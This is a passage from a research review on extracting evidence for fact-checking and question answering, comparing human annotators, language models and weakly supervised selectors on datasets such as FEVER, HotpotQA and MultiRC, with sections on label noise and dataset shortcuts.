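*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between people and language models at extracting evidence. The researchers collected 186 claims from comments under Czech and Slovak news articles, each with a relevant text. Two people from a pool of eight non-experts independently highlighted the smallest part of the text that supported each claim. The researchers then gave the same task to a range of language models.

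The score is F1 over words, calculated after pairing each phrase in one set with its closest match in the other. It doesn't penalize an annotator for marking fewer phrases. The two sets of human labels scored 48 against each other. Against one of those sets, DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 55 and Qwen3 14B scored 56, so both matched it better than the other human labels did. Much larger models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion parameters, did no better. Simple word matching scored below 18.

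The comparison favours the models in two ways. Every model agreed more with that set of human labels than with the other set, which annotators had made with a different tool. The scores also exclude invalid outputs, which were usually invalid because the model had not copied the text word for word. Mixtral 8x7B failed in this way for 61.8% of the claims. Qwen2.5 72B had the fewest invalid outputs, but the larger gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, was unexpectedly unreliable. If models fail more often on difficult texts, excluding the failures raises their scores.

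Invalid output is fairly easy to prevent when the evidence consists of whole sentences. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which labels evidence for claims in scientific papers, numbers the sentences and has language models return the numbers. Its labelling models usually selected the same central evidence but different amounts of the surrounding text. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues had the model write out the sentences and then matched each one to the source, and fewer than 0.1% had no match.

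He and colleagues checked whether research papers support the claims that other papers cite them for. GPT-5-mini selected up to ten sentences from the full text of the cited paper. It worked much better when the same model first rewrote the claim, keeping only the part that the citation was meant to support:

| Query given to GPT-5-mini | Recall of expert evidence | Evidence F1 | Average verdict F1 of nine small readers |
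|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 50% | 46% | 0.439 |
| Rewritten claim | 64% | 62% | 0.551 |
| None; experts chose the evidence | – | – | 0.550 |

GPT-5-mini missed more than a third of the sentences that experts had marked, yet the readers did as well with its selections as with the experts'. The experts had marked about seven sentences per claim, some of them redundant, so many of the missing sentences probably repeated evidence that the model had found. A person checking the verdict might not need them either.

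Verdict accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model selects evidence. Among the untrained systems that Nayakanti and colleagues tested on contracts in 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest verdict accuracy (0.808), but its evidence F1 of 0.493 only matched that of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gave fewer correct verdicts but selected better evidence.

#### When people are the ones who are wrong

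Low agreement with people doesn't always mean the model is wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, marking errors in computer-written texts such as weather forecasts. They reviewed 216 model annotations from this task and from propaganda detection, without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% fully correct. They also judged 45.3% of 108 crowdworker annotations from the error-marking task correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying test. The correct model annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, or 51% if the type of error was ignored.

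Experts are harder to replace than crowdworkers. On propaganda, the expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the best model agreed with them at only 0.16. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people's markings of translation errors had an overlap score of 0.45 with each other but at most 0.31 with newer models' markings.

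### What the labels cost

Kasner and colleagues also give the cost of human and model labels for the same texts:

| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 texts | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9 seconds |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 22 seconds |

The crowdworkers cost about 48 times as much as Claude and 139 times as much as o3-mini. These figures leave out the cost of writing guidelines and checking the results. Detailed guidelines improved the models' labels, and Kasner and colleagues recommend comparing a model's labels with experts' labels on a sample before using the model. People therefore still need to label some examples, but the cost of this doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

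He and colleagues put the cost of selecting evidence sentences from a full research paper with a language model at about one cent per citation, but they don't give a human cost. At that rate, selecting evidence for all 185,445 FEVER claims would cost about $1,850, and probably less because Wikipedia introductions are much shorter than papers. By the earlier estimate, FEVER's annotators needed about 7,700 hours, though they also had to find the right pages and give verdicts.

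### Ranking evidence for a reader

If a selector returns too few sentences, a person can't check the verdict, and if it returns too many, the person wastes time. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, avoid having to choose a number by ranking every sentence and letting the person stop when satisfied.

Their main score depends on how far down the list a person has to read. If the first sufficient set of evidence is complete after r sentences, and the smallest sufficient set has m sentences, the score is

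1 / (r − m + 1)

One claim describes "Telos" as an album by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it requires one sentence that identifies the band as Forevermore and another that states that the band formed in Indianapolis. If these sentences rank first and third, r is 3, m is 2 and the score is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

Alt and colleagues tested rankings on 1,000 claims, taking 400 each from FEVER and HoVer, a multi-hop dataset, and 200 from WICE, which uses claims from Wikipedia articles. They had language models either rank all the sentences in one pass or pick the best next sentence repeatedly, taking into account those already chosen:

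| Method | All claims | One sentence needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Text similarity | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| ReasonRank 7B, a model trained for ranking | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, one pass | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence at a time | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 235B, one sentence at a time | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

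When one sentence was enough, the trained ranker performed almost as well as the much larger language models. Choosing one sentence at a time helped mainly when the claim needed several sentences, as it helped trained selectors on MuSiQue. The entailment model failed on those claims for the same reason that Yeo and colleagues' entailment model failed on BoolQ. Alt and colleagues did not train a ranker on the evidence labels in these datasets, so the results don't show that a language model beats a selector trained for the task.

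The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem before answering, did better still. On half of the claims, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. It put a smallest sufficient set at the top of the list for 79.4% of claims, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4o. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored only 0.63, because it often analysed the sentences at length without naming its choice.

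Five computer science students then checked 100 claims using either GPT-4o's ranking or a fixed selection made by a language model:

| Result | Ranking | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decision | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

The fixed selections often left out necessary evidence, and the students had no way to ask for more. They rarely made wrong decisions with either method, so the ranking helped mainly by letting them keep reading. With the ranking, they read 0.6 sentences more than the minimum of 1.88. The study was small, but it directly measures whether people can use the evidence, which sentence F1 does not.

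### Finding evidence in a model's attention

A language model's internal calculations can also indicate which sentences matter, without the model writing anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel*, use the attention heads of a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Each head assigns weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token at a given point. The method works as follows:

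1. The model processes the text and then the question.
2. At the last position in the prompt, a program measures what share of each head's attention to the text goes to each sentence.
3. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, turns these shares into a score for the sentence.

If a head gives 0.20 of its attention to the text as a whole and 0.05 to one sentence, that sentence's share is 0.25. The model has 24 layers with 14 heads each, so every sentence gets 336 such numbers, a₁ to a₃₃₆. The probe then calculates

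score = σ(w₁a₁ + … + w₃₃₆a₃₃₆ + b)

where σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, leaving the language model unchanged.

The training labels mark sentences that contain the answer, plus HotpotQA's supporting facts. These human-labelled facts give the probe some examples of bridge sentences, so Sentinel still depends partly on human annotation. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered well with the text and badly without it, because the model's attention to the text is more likely to be informative for those questions.

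The selections were tested on twelve question-answering and summarization tasks with long texts, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens per text. With Qwen2.5 7B as the reader, they scored 35.87 on average, compared with 36.27 for the full text and 28.72 for sentences chosen by unweighted attention. Learning how to combine the attention heads therefore raised the score by 7.15 points. Some heads get negative weights, and setting those weights to zero lowered the score to 34.71. Several of these heads attend mostly to the question or to tokens that carry little information.

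The score of a stronger reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fell more, from 43.10 with the full text to 40.79 with the selected sentences. Using an 8-billion-parameter model for the attention measurements raised the second score to 43.05. These scores measure the reader's output, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the selected sentences match the evidence human annotators chose.

Because the probe has few weights to learn, it doesn't need many labels. With 500 training examples it scored 35.17, only 0.70 points below the result with 3,000. One person could label 500 examples in about 21 hours at 2.5 minutes each, the pace assumed earlier for FEVER.

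## How do label errors become wrong evidence?

Every source of evidence labels makes mistakes. FEVER's annotators missed about 28% of the evidence that experts found, string matching misses every bridge sentence, and language models leave out passages that people would mark. The number of mistakes matters, but a selector can learn less well from labels whose mistakes all affect one kind of sentence than from labels with more mistakes scattered across many kinds.

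Weak supervision uses no sentence labels, so it avoids errors in them, and its verdict labels are usually correct. It is still difficult because many different selections of sentences can lead to the same correct verdict.

### Mistakes spread evenly

Take all the sentences that look alike to a selector, and let P(evidence) be the share of them that really are evidence. Let a be the chance that the labels mark a non-evidence sentence as evidence, and b the chance that they leave an evidence sentence unmarked. A positive label is either correct, with probability (1 − b) P(evidence), or false, with probability a(1 − P(evidence)). Adding the two gives

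P(label = 1) = a + (1 − a − b) P(evidence)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the formula this way, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same relation for a different kind of training objective. With enough data, a selector learns the probability that a sentence is labeled positive, but its users want the probability that the sentence is evidence.

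If a and b are the same for every sentence and add up to less than 1, the two probabilities rise together. The sentence most likely to be evidence still gets the highest score, so the ranking survives. Cut-offs shift, however. With FEVER's miss rate and no false positives, a is 0 and b is 0.28:

| True probability of being evidence | Probability the selector learns |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 |
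| 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 |

A selector that keeps sentences scoring above 0.5 now keeps only those with a true probability above 0.69, since 0.5 / 0.72 = 0.69. Keeping the top five sentences instead avoids this problem. Lowering the cut-off to 0.36 also avoids it, but requires an estimate of b or some clean labels for tuning.

If a and b add up to exactly 1, the labels contain no information about evidence. Above 1, the ranking reverses.

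The cut-off of 0.5 remains correct if a and b are equal and below 0.5. When both are 0.2, for example, the learned probability is 0.2 + 0.6 P(evidence), which equals 0.5 exactly when P(evidence) does. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity, because a learner can ignore the label errors and still find the best classifier. Evidence labels rarely meet this condition, since annotators overlook evidence much more often than they mark irrelevant sentences as evidence.

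Label errors can lower sentence F1 even when positive and negative labels are equally likely to be flipped. The best cut-off for F1 is usually below 0.5, and Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that every cut-off other than 0.5 moves by an amount that depends on the error rate. If the best cut-off on clean labels is 0.3, it becomes 0.34 for sentences with an error rate of 0.1 and 0.46 for those with an error rate of 0.4, so no single cut-off is right for both.

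### Mistakes concentrated on one kind of sentence

Suppose that half of all evidence sentences are bridge sentences, and that two sets of labels each miss half the evidence without marking any wrong sentences. Both have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50. One set misses sentences at random, and the other misses all the bridge sentences:

| Sentence | True probability of being evidence | Learned from random misses | Learned when the labels miss every bridge sentence |
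|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Bridge sentence | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Resembles an answer but is probably irrelevant | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

When labels miss evidence at random, a cut-off of 0.25 selects the same sentences as a cut-off of 0.5 would with perfect labels. But when the labels miss every bridge sentence, the selector ranks the bridge sentence below the irrelevant one, so no cut-off can select the first without the second. Ten times as much training data would only lower the selector's scores for bridge sentences further.

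String matching produces this second pattern. A selector trained on its labels learns to find sentences that contain the answer rather than sentences that give evidence for it. Labelling one passage at a time with a language model, as Chirkova and colleagues did, probably causes a milder version of the same error.

Real selectors can do better than the figures in the table. Tungsununtham and colleagues' selector found 75.83% of HotpotQA's supporting facts after training only on answer matches. It kept a lot of text, and it may not have been able to tell bridge sentences from sentences containing the answer. If the two kinds look alike, the selector learns one average score for both. A more capable selector could therefore do worse with these labels, because it can learn to tell the two kinds apart.

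Menon and colleagues also worked out when a ranking stays correct even though some sentences are mislabeled more often than others. Roughly, mistakes must be most common for borderline sentences and become rarer as the right label becomes more obvious. They think this reasonably describes human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. It doesn't describe string matching, which misses a bridge sentence even when it obviously belongs in the evidence.

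#### Correcting for missing labels

When some evidence is unlabelled but every labelled sentence is evidence, the data consist of known positives and sentences whose status is unknown. Training on such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. The chance that a true positive is labelled, 1 − b in the notation above, is its propensity score. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) distinguishes data in which this score is constant from data in which it depends on the example's features.

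Whether a positive example gets labelled often depends on its features. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples tend to be the easiest to obtain or the most obviously positive. A program can compensate if it has the propensity scores, which are the probabilities that different kinds of positive examples get labelled. If labels catch a quarter of some kind of evidence, each labelled example of that kind can roughly stand in for four. According to *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), learning requires further assumptions if nobody knows how the labels arose. Bekker and colleagues still got better classifiers by allowing for labelling bias without knowing its exact form.

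Reweighting can't help the selector find bridge sentences under string matching. Their propensity score is 0, so there are no labelled examples to give extra weight. The selector needs at least some labels from another source, such as the small sets of human labels that Pruthi and colleagues used.

Human labels also have systematic gaps. For example, FEVER's annotators left the later entries in a list of films unticked. These gaps do less harm than a missing bridge sentence, because the first entry is enough to check the claim, while nothing else in the evidence can replace the bridge sentence.

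### Claims that give away the verdict

A correct verdict can provide little information about which sentences are evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. The model gave the right verdict 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same verdict. A leading system that did use evidence was only about 8 percentage points more accurate.

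The wording of the claims explains much of this. FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, refuted claims contain 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to". The claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, which Pavlíček and colleagues' reader got wrong, follows the same pattern.

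World knowledge could also help a model guess. An older kind of model scored 57.3% when Schuster and colleagues trained it with word representations learned from other text, and 54.1% when they used random ones. Most of its success therefore came from patterns in FEVER itself. Current language models encode far more information about Wikipedia's subjects, so world knowledge probably contributes more to their guesses.

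The problem is larger on the two-verdict version of FEVER that most weakly supervised selectors use. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 79.09% on a two-verdict version from claims alone and 92.24% with evidence, a gain of only 13 points.

This weakens the training signal for the selector. Suppose it gives the gold sentence a probability of 0.20 and spreads the other 0.80 over irrelevant sentences. The reader gives the right verdict a probability of 0.98 when it sees the gold sentence. Under the marginal likelihood, training moves the gold sentence's probability towards its share of the total:

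| Reader's probability for the right verdict without the gold sentence | Gold sentence's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (the claim gives no clue) | 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.400) = 33% |
| 0.88 (the claim contains "failed to") | 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.704) = 22% |

Starting from 20%, the gold sentence gains 13 points if the claim is neutral and 2 if it contains the phrase.

Schuster and colleagues built a test set to find out whether trained models use the evidence. For each of 239 claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a second pair with the opposite facts and the same verdict. For example, one original pair has a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence saying so, and the new pair calls him American in both places. Swapping the evidence between these pairs creates two refuted claims, so each original pair yields four examples, for a total of 956. Every phrase in a claim appears equally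 often with each verdict, so a model can't predict the verdict from the claim alone.

BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on the newly written pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This drop may slightly overstate how much the models relied on wording, because some of the new evidence is false in the real world. A model can therefore also answer incorrectly by relying on facts learned in training, such as those about Tim Roth.

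### Questions that need only one paragraph

HotpotQA has a different shortcut. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there and ignore the reserve.

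A BERT model that reads each paragraph separately, and therefore cannot combine two, reached an answer F1 of 67.08, close to the best systems of the time. People could also answer without combining paragraphs. On bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when the researchers removed the gold paragraph that did not contain the answer.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, leaving out 4 with bad answers:

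| What the question requires | Share |
|---|---|
| Combining both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the irrelevant paragraphs are too easy to rule out | 35% |
| One paragraph, because the question contains more detail than it needs | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |

The question about the actress who played Corliss Archer is in the 35%.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) reported a similar result for single sentences. A model that scored each sentence separately picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice.

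Because of these shortcuts, weak supervision does little to train a selector to keep bridge sentences, as in the Emily Beecham example. The reader model can answer "pygmy chimpanzee" from the bonobo paragraph alone, but a person who sees only that paragraph cannot check that the reserve protects bonobos.

#### Finding both facts without connecting them

Gold labels don't force a model to connect facts either. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, measured how much of a model's score it could get without doing so:

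1. They removed one of the two gold paragraphs and ran the model.
2. They put it back, removed the other, and ran the model again.
3. They took the more confident of the two answers and pooled the evidence from both runs.

Neither run includes both gold paragraphs, so the pooled result cannot come from combining them. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting what it could score without combining the paragraphs. HotpotQA's much weaker original baseline had about as many points left.

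XLNet trained on the shortened texts reached a sentence F1 of 75.7 for supporting facts. A high evidence score is therefore poor proof that a selector followed the chain from question to answer. The sentences it found are still the right ones, and a person can use them. The shortcut is a greater risk under weak supervision, because there it affects which sentences the selector chooses.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test unfairly penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact and correctly connects it to the rest. This weakness matters more for newer models.

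### Selections that encode the verdict

When a selector and a reader are trained together, the selected text can become a code for the label instead of evidence for it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. The reader can then give the right label every time from the shortest possible selection. This satisfies the training objective perfectly, but the punctuation doesn't explain why a review is positive or negative.

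This requires a selector that can predict the label from the full text. Yu and colleagues showed the effect by giving the selector a predicted label as an extra input. On beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, the reader's accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, nearly matching the 87.59% it reached with the full text. But the precision of the selected words against human annotations fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water and called it "pretty gross", the selector picked a full stop followed by "looks", then "no" twice.

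Selecting whole sentences makes it harder, but still possible, for a selector to encode the label in its choice of text. For example, it could keep the first sentence for "supported" and the last for "refuted". The reader could still predict labels accurately, so detecting the problem requires examining the selected sentences or the text left out.

#### Checking what the selector leaves behind

Yu and colleagues prevented the code by adding a third model, which tries to predict the label from the unselected text. If the selector has kept only punctuation, all the useful words are still in the remainder and the third model succeeds. The selector then pays a penalty of

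max(reader's loss − third model's loss + h, 0)

where h is the required gap between the two. With h at 0.5, a reader's loss of 0.2 and a third model's loss of 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. If the selector moves the useful words into the selection and the third model's loss rises to 0.9, the penalty disappears.

| Selector for beer reviews | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
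|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 82.05 | 86.14 | 79.98 |
| The same, with the third model | 83.45 | 86.54 | 85.16 |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 | 59.63 |
| The same, with the third model | 86.16 | 85.67 | 79.40 |

The third model restored almost all the lost precision but lowered accuracy by one point. It also improved recall for the older method, which had been leaving out useful words. The penalty would not remove every shortcut. If a word like "horror" predicts the label, leaving it unselected helps the third model, so the penalty can encourage the selector to include it. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in a task about relations between words, where their selector picked "loans" as part of the reason for linking a company with its software.

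### Answers that are too easy to guess

The form of the answer also affects how much a selector can learn. When a classifier replaced HUG's text-generating reader, HUG selected much worse evidence on MultiRC, but not on FEVER. Zhao and colleagues say that MultiRC's questions can be guessed, whereas nobody can verify FEVER's claims without evidence.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with a claim-only accuracy of 79% on two-verdict FEVER. A better explanation may be that most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, often one that closely resembles the claim, so a weak signal is enough to find it. MultiRC's evidence is spread over several sentences, and the selector needs a stronger signal. The comparison also changed the model along with the form of the output, since the generator was BART and the classifier was RoBERTa.

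Chen and Durrett offer some support for the idea that models learn more from richer answers. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.01%, and one that also read the paragraphs scored 70.01%. The same reader scored 76.01% on the multiple-choice test when it was trained to find the answer phrase in the text. A model trained this way can't eliminate wrong options during training, because it has to find the answer among all the phrases in the text. Their options were random names, so the answers to a carefully written test would be harder to guess.

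### Removing the shortcuts

#### Changing how the reader trains

Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to claims that break the usual pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". After weighting, 35% of occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, close to the third expected from an even split.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains the reader with a product-of-experts method, which multiplies the reader's probabilities by those of a claim-only model, rescales the products to add up to 1, and calculates the loss from the result. Suppose the correct verdict is "refuted", the claim-only model gives it a probability of 0.9, and the reader is undecided between two verdicts. The combined probability is also 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 instead of the 0.69 it would be for the reader alone. The reader therefore gains little by learning the give-away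 phrase and has to improve on claims that the claim-only model gets wrong. After training, the program discards the claim-only model.

This raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points. Giving less weight to claims that the claim-only model already gets right raised it by 7.5 points.

Both methods require someone to have noticed that claims alone predict the verdict. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by replacing the claim-only model with a very small model that sees both claim and evidence, on the assumption that a small model will mostly learn shortcuts:

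| Method | Accuracy on ordinary FEVER | Accuracy on the symmetric test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted claims | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 |
| Product with a claim-only model | 86.0 → 84.5 | 56.5 → 66.3 |
| Product with a small model | 85.6 → 82.0 | 55.1 → 60.0 |
| Product with a small model, plus the ordinary loss | 85.6 → 85.3 | 55.1 → 57.9 |

Knowing the shortcut in advance clearly helped, but even the best result is about 18 points below the same model's score on ordinary FEVER. A selector trained with such a reader would probably choose better sentences, because the reader would depend more on the text it receives. These experiments did not test this, since they supplied the evidence and scored only the verdicts.

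#### Changing the data

Balanced data address the cause of the problem. Bekoulis and colleagues describe VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two similar pieces of evidence, one supporting it and one contradicting it. Changes to Wikipedia produce such pairs naturally. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon was true until July 2019 and false afterwards. Because the claim is the same in both cases, a model cannot predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone. Writing such pairs by hand is expensive, and Schuster and colleagues ruled it out for a training set.

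For HotpotQA, Min and colleagues looked for irrelevant paragraphs that would fool their single-paragraph model:

| Irrelevant paragraphs in the test | Trained on the original paragraphs | Trained on the misleading ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Misleading | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Misleading and about the same type of thing | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new paragraphs cut the score by 20 points, but retraining recovered about two-thirds of those points. The model still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have learned other shortcuts.

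Trivedi and colleagues did better by removing evidence instead of adding distractions. A program makes three versions of each question, one with both gold paragraphs and two that each lack one of them. The model has to classify each version as having enough information or not, and it gets no credit for its answer if any classification is wrong. A model that doesn't use the link between two facts has trouble detecting that one is missing.

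With this method, XLNet could reach an answer F1 of only 40.7 without connecting facts, down from 59.8. Its F1 for answers and supporting sentences together was 36, compared with 47 on a dataset with misleading paragraphs and 33 with both changes combined. The method depends on human evidence labels to identify which paragraphs to remove.

#### Using gold labels to find shortcuts

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, use human labels for a quarter of the training data to find the shortcuts themselves:

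1. They train a selector on verdicts alone, which allows it to pick up shortcuts.
2. They run it on the examples with human-marked evidence.
3. If it selects three or more consecutive words that people did not mark, they treat the phrase as a shortcut. In a negative film review, one such phrase reports a lukewarm response on review sites.
4. They train the reader to give every verdict the same probability when it sees only that phrase.

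Another version trains a model to imitate the shortcuts it would expect in texts without evidence labels. The scores below are F1 over individual words:

| Training | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of gold labels, no search for shortcuts | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| With shortcuts found in the labelled data | 46.6 | 56.2 |
| With imitated shortcuts as well | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| Either version, with shortcut words replaced to make extra examples | 47.5 to 49.0 | 40.3 to 56.1 |
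| Information bottleneck with 25% of gold labels | 63.9 | 54.0 |
| All gold labels, similar model | 68.9 | 59.4 |

Finding shortcuts raised the model's scores by about six points on FEVER and one or two on MultiRC, compared with the same model without them. But Paranjape and colleagues' information bottleneck, given the same share of gold labels, did far better on FEVER without looking for shortcuts. The extra examples made most of the MultiRC results much worse.

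Step 3 may cause part of the problem because it assumes that annotators marked all the evidence. If a selector picks a valid film entry that FEVER's annotators left unmarked, the program labels it as a shortcut and trains the reader to ignore it.

Finding shortcuts was more useful for new kinds of text. Yue and colleagues trained selectors on long film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested them on short reviews by professional critics. The selector trained on verdicts alone had a verdict F1 of 45.3. Adding a quarter of the gold labels raised this to 75.9, and finding shortcuts raised it to between 79.4 and 79.9, so most of the gain came from the human labels.

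## How far apart are the approaches on the same tests?

In the broadest published comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that selectors trained on gold labels picked the best evidence on all four datasets. These selectors beat the group's own model, HUG, which was trained only on answers, by 10 to 31 points, but the systems differ in much more than their labels.

On HotpotQA, the comparison includes Tu and colleagues' supervised system and the selector that Chen and colleagues trained on entity chains produced by rules. On FEVER and MultiRC, it includes supervised versions of two models based on the same small BERT, one from Glockner and colleagues and the other from *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021).

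| Dataset | System | Training for the selector | Sentence F1 | Answer or verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Tu and colleagues | Gold labels | 87.4 | 80.8 |
| HotpotQA | Chen and colleagues | Entity chains | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| HotpotQA | HUG | Answers only | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| MuSiQue | Select-and-answer model | Gold labels | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| MuSiQue | HUG | Answers only | 44.4 | 39.1 |
| FEVER | Glockner and colleagues | Gold labels | 91.4 | 91.1 |
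| FEVER | Atanasova and colleagues | Gold labels | 94.4 | 89.7 |
| FEVER | HUG | Verdicts only | 84.1 | 94.3 |
| MultiRC | Glockner and colleagues | Gold labels | 46.1 | 67.4 |
| MultiRC | Atanasova and colleagues | Gold labels | 79.4 | 71.7 |
| MultiRC | HUG | Answers only | 55.6 | 75.5 |

The MuSiQue rows are the least reliable. Zhao and colleagues attribute the supervised scores to Tu and colleagues' system, but both scores exactly match the published test scores of a different model with a similar design. That model's 75.2 was scored on whole paragraphs, because MuSiQue has no sentence labels. Zhao and colleagues call their own figure sentence F1 but don't explain what they scored it against.

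### Where the gap is large

HUG trails the best supervised system by 10 points on FEVER, 15 on HotpotQA, 24 on MultiRC and 31 on MuSiQue. One sentence is enough evidence for 98.7% of the training claims in this version of FEVER, whereas the other three datasets were designed to require several pieces of evidence. It seems that a selector trained on verdicts and answers can learn to find one good sentence but is much worse at learning to put together a set of sentences.

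The number of evidence sentences is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. HotpotQA has about 2.4 evidence sentences per question and MultiRC about 2.3, yet the gap on MultiRC is nine points wider. The amount of training data fits the pattern at least as well. FEVER has about 98,000 training examples, HotpotQA 90,000, MultiRC 24,000 and MuSiQue 20,000, and the gap widens with each smaller training set. A selector that has to infer the evidence may need more examples than one that learns from marked sentences. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

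The pattern also depends on measuring the gap in points. If we instead take the ratio of the systems' shortfalls from a perfect score, HUG does worst on FEVER relative to the best supervised system. Its shortfall there is 15.9 points, 2.8 times the supervised system's 5.6. On each of the other datasets, the ratio is about 2.2.

### Answers suffer less than evidence

On HotpotQA, HUG is 15 points behind the supervised systems in evidence but only 7 behind in answers. On MuSiQue, the gaps are 31 and 13 points, respectively. HUG gives better outputs than the supervised systems on FEVER and MultiRC, probably because it is about seven times their size.

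One reason is that some HotpotQA questions can be answered from only one of their two gold documents. Zhao and colleagues looked for questions that HUG had answered correctly after selecting just one of the two. One example is a question about which country Watertown International Airport and Blue Grass Airport are in. The wording implies that both are in the same country, so the page on the Watertown airport is enough to answer "United States".

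Rule-made labels also lower answer scores less than evidence scores. Chen and colleagues' reader had an answer F1 of 75.4 when given the gold sentences and 70.3 when given the selector's five best chains combined, although those chains had a sentence F1 of only 65.6. Crowd workers given the selector's chains were "quite confident" on 37 of the 50 questions, slightly more than with the gold sentences.

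### A supervised system that scored below HUG

On MultiRC, Glockner and colleagues' supervised model scored 46.1, nine points below HUG, so gold labels don't guarantee a better selector. The problem here was the model's design rather than its labels. This version can select only one sentence, and every MultiRC question needs at least two. Based on the number of evidence sentences in the training data, even a perfect selector limited to one sentence would score only about 62.

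A version that can select two sentences scored 51.4, still below HUG. It encodes each sentence separately, whereas Atanasova and colleagues encode the question and the whole document together and let the model select any number of sentences. Their model scored 78.3 with the same kind of labels. An extra training objective, which keeps the sentence scores stable when the program hides random words, raised this to 79.4. The two supervised MultiRC systems in the table are 33 points apart, a larger gap than the one between HUG and the better system.

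Even that system gave the right output with complete evidence for only 19.3% of MultiRC examples.

### Separating the labels from the models

HUG has 761 million parameters and Tu and colleagues' system has 790 million, so the two models compared on HotpotQA are similar in size. The supervised models on FEVER and MultiRC have only 110 million. Size affects the results, since a version of HUG with 221 million parameters scored 2.6 points lower in evidence F1 on FEVER and 10.2 points lower on MuSiQue than the larger version. The table therefore probably understates the benefit of gold labels on FEVER and MultiRC.

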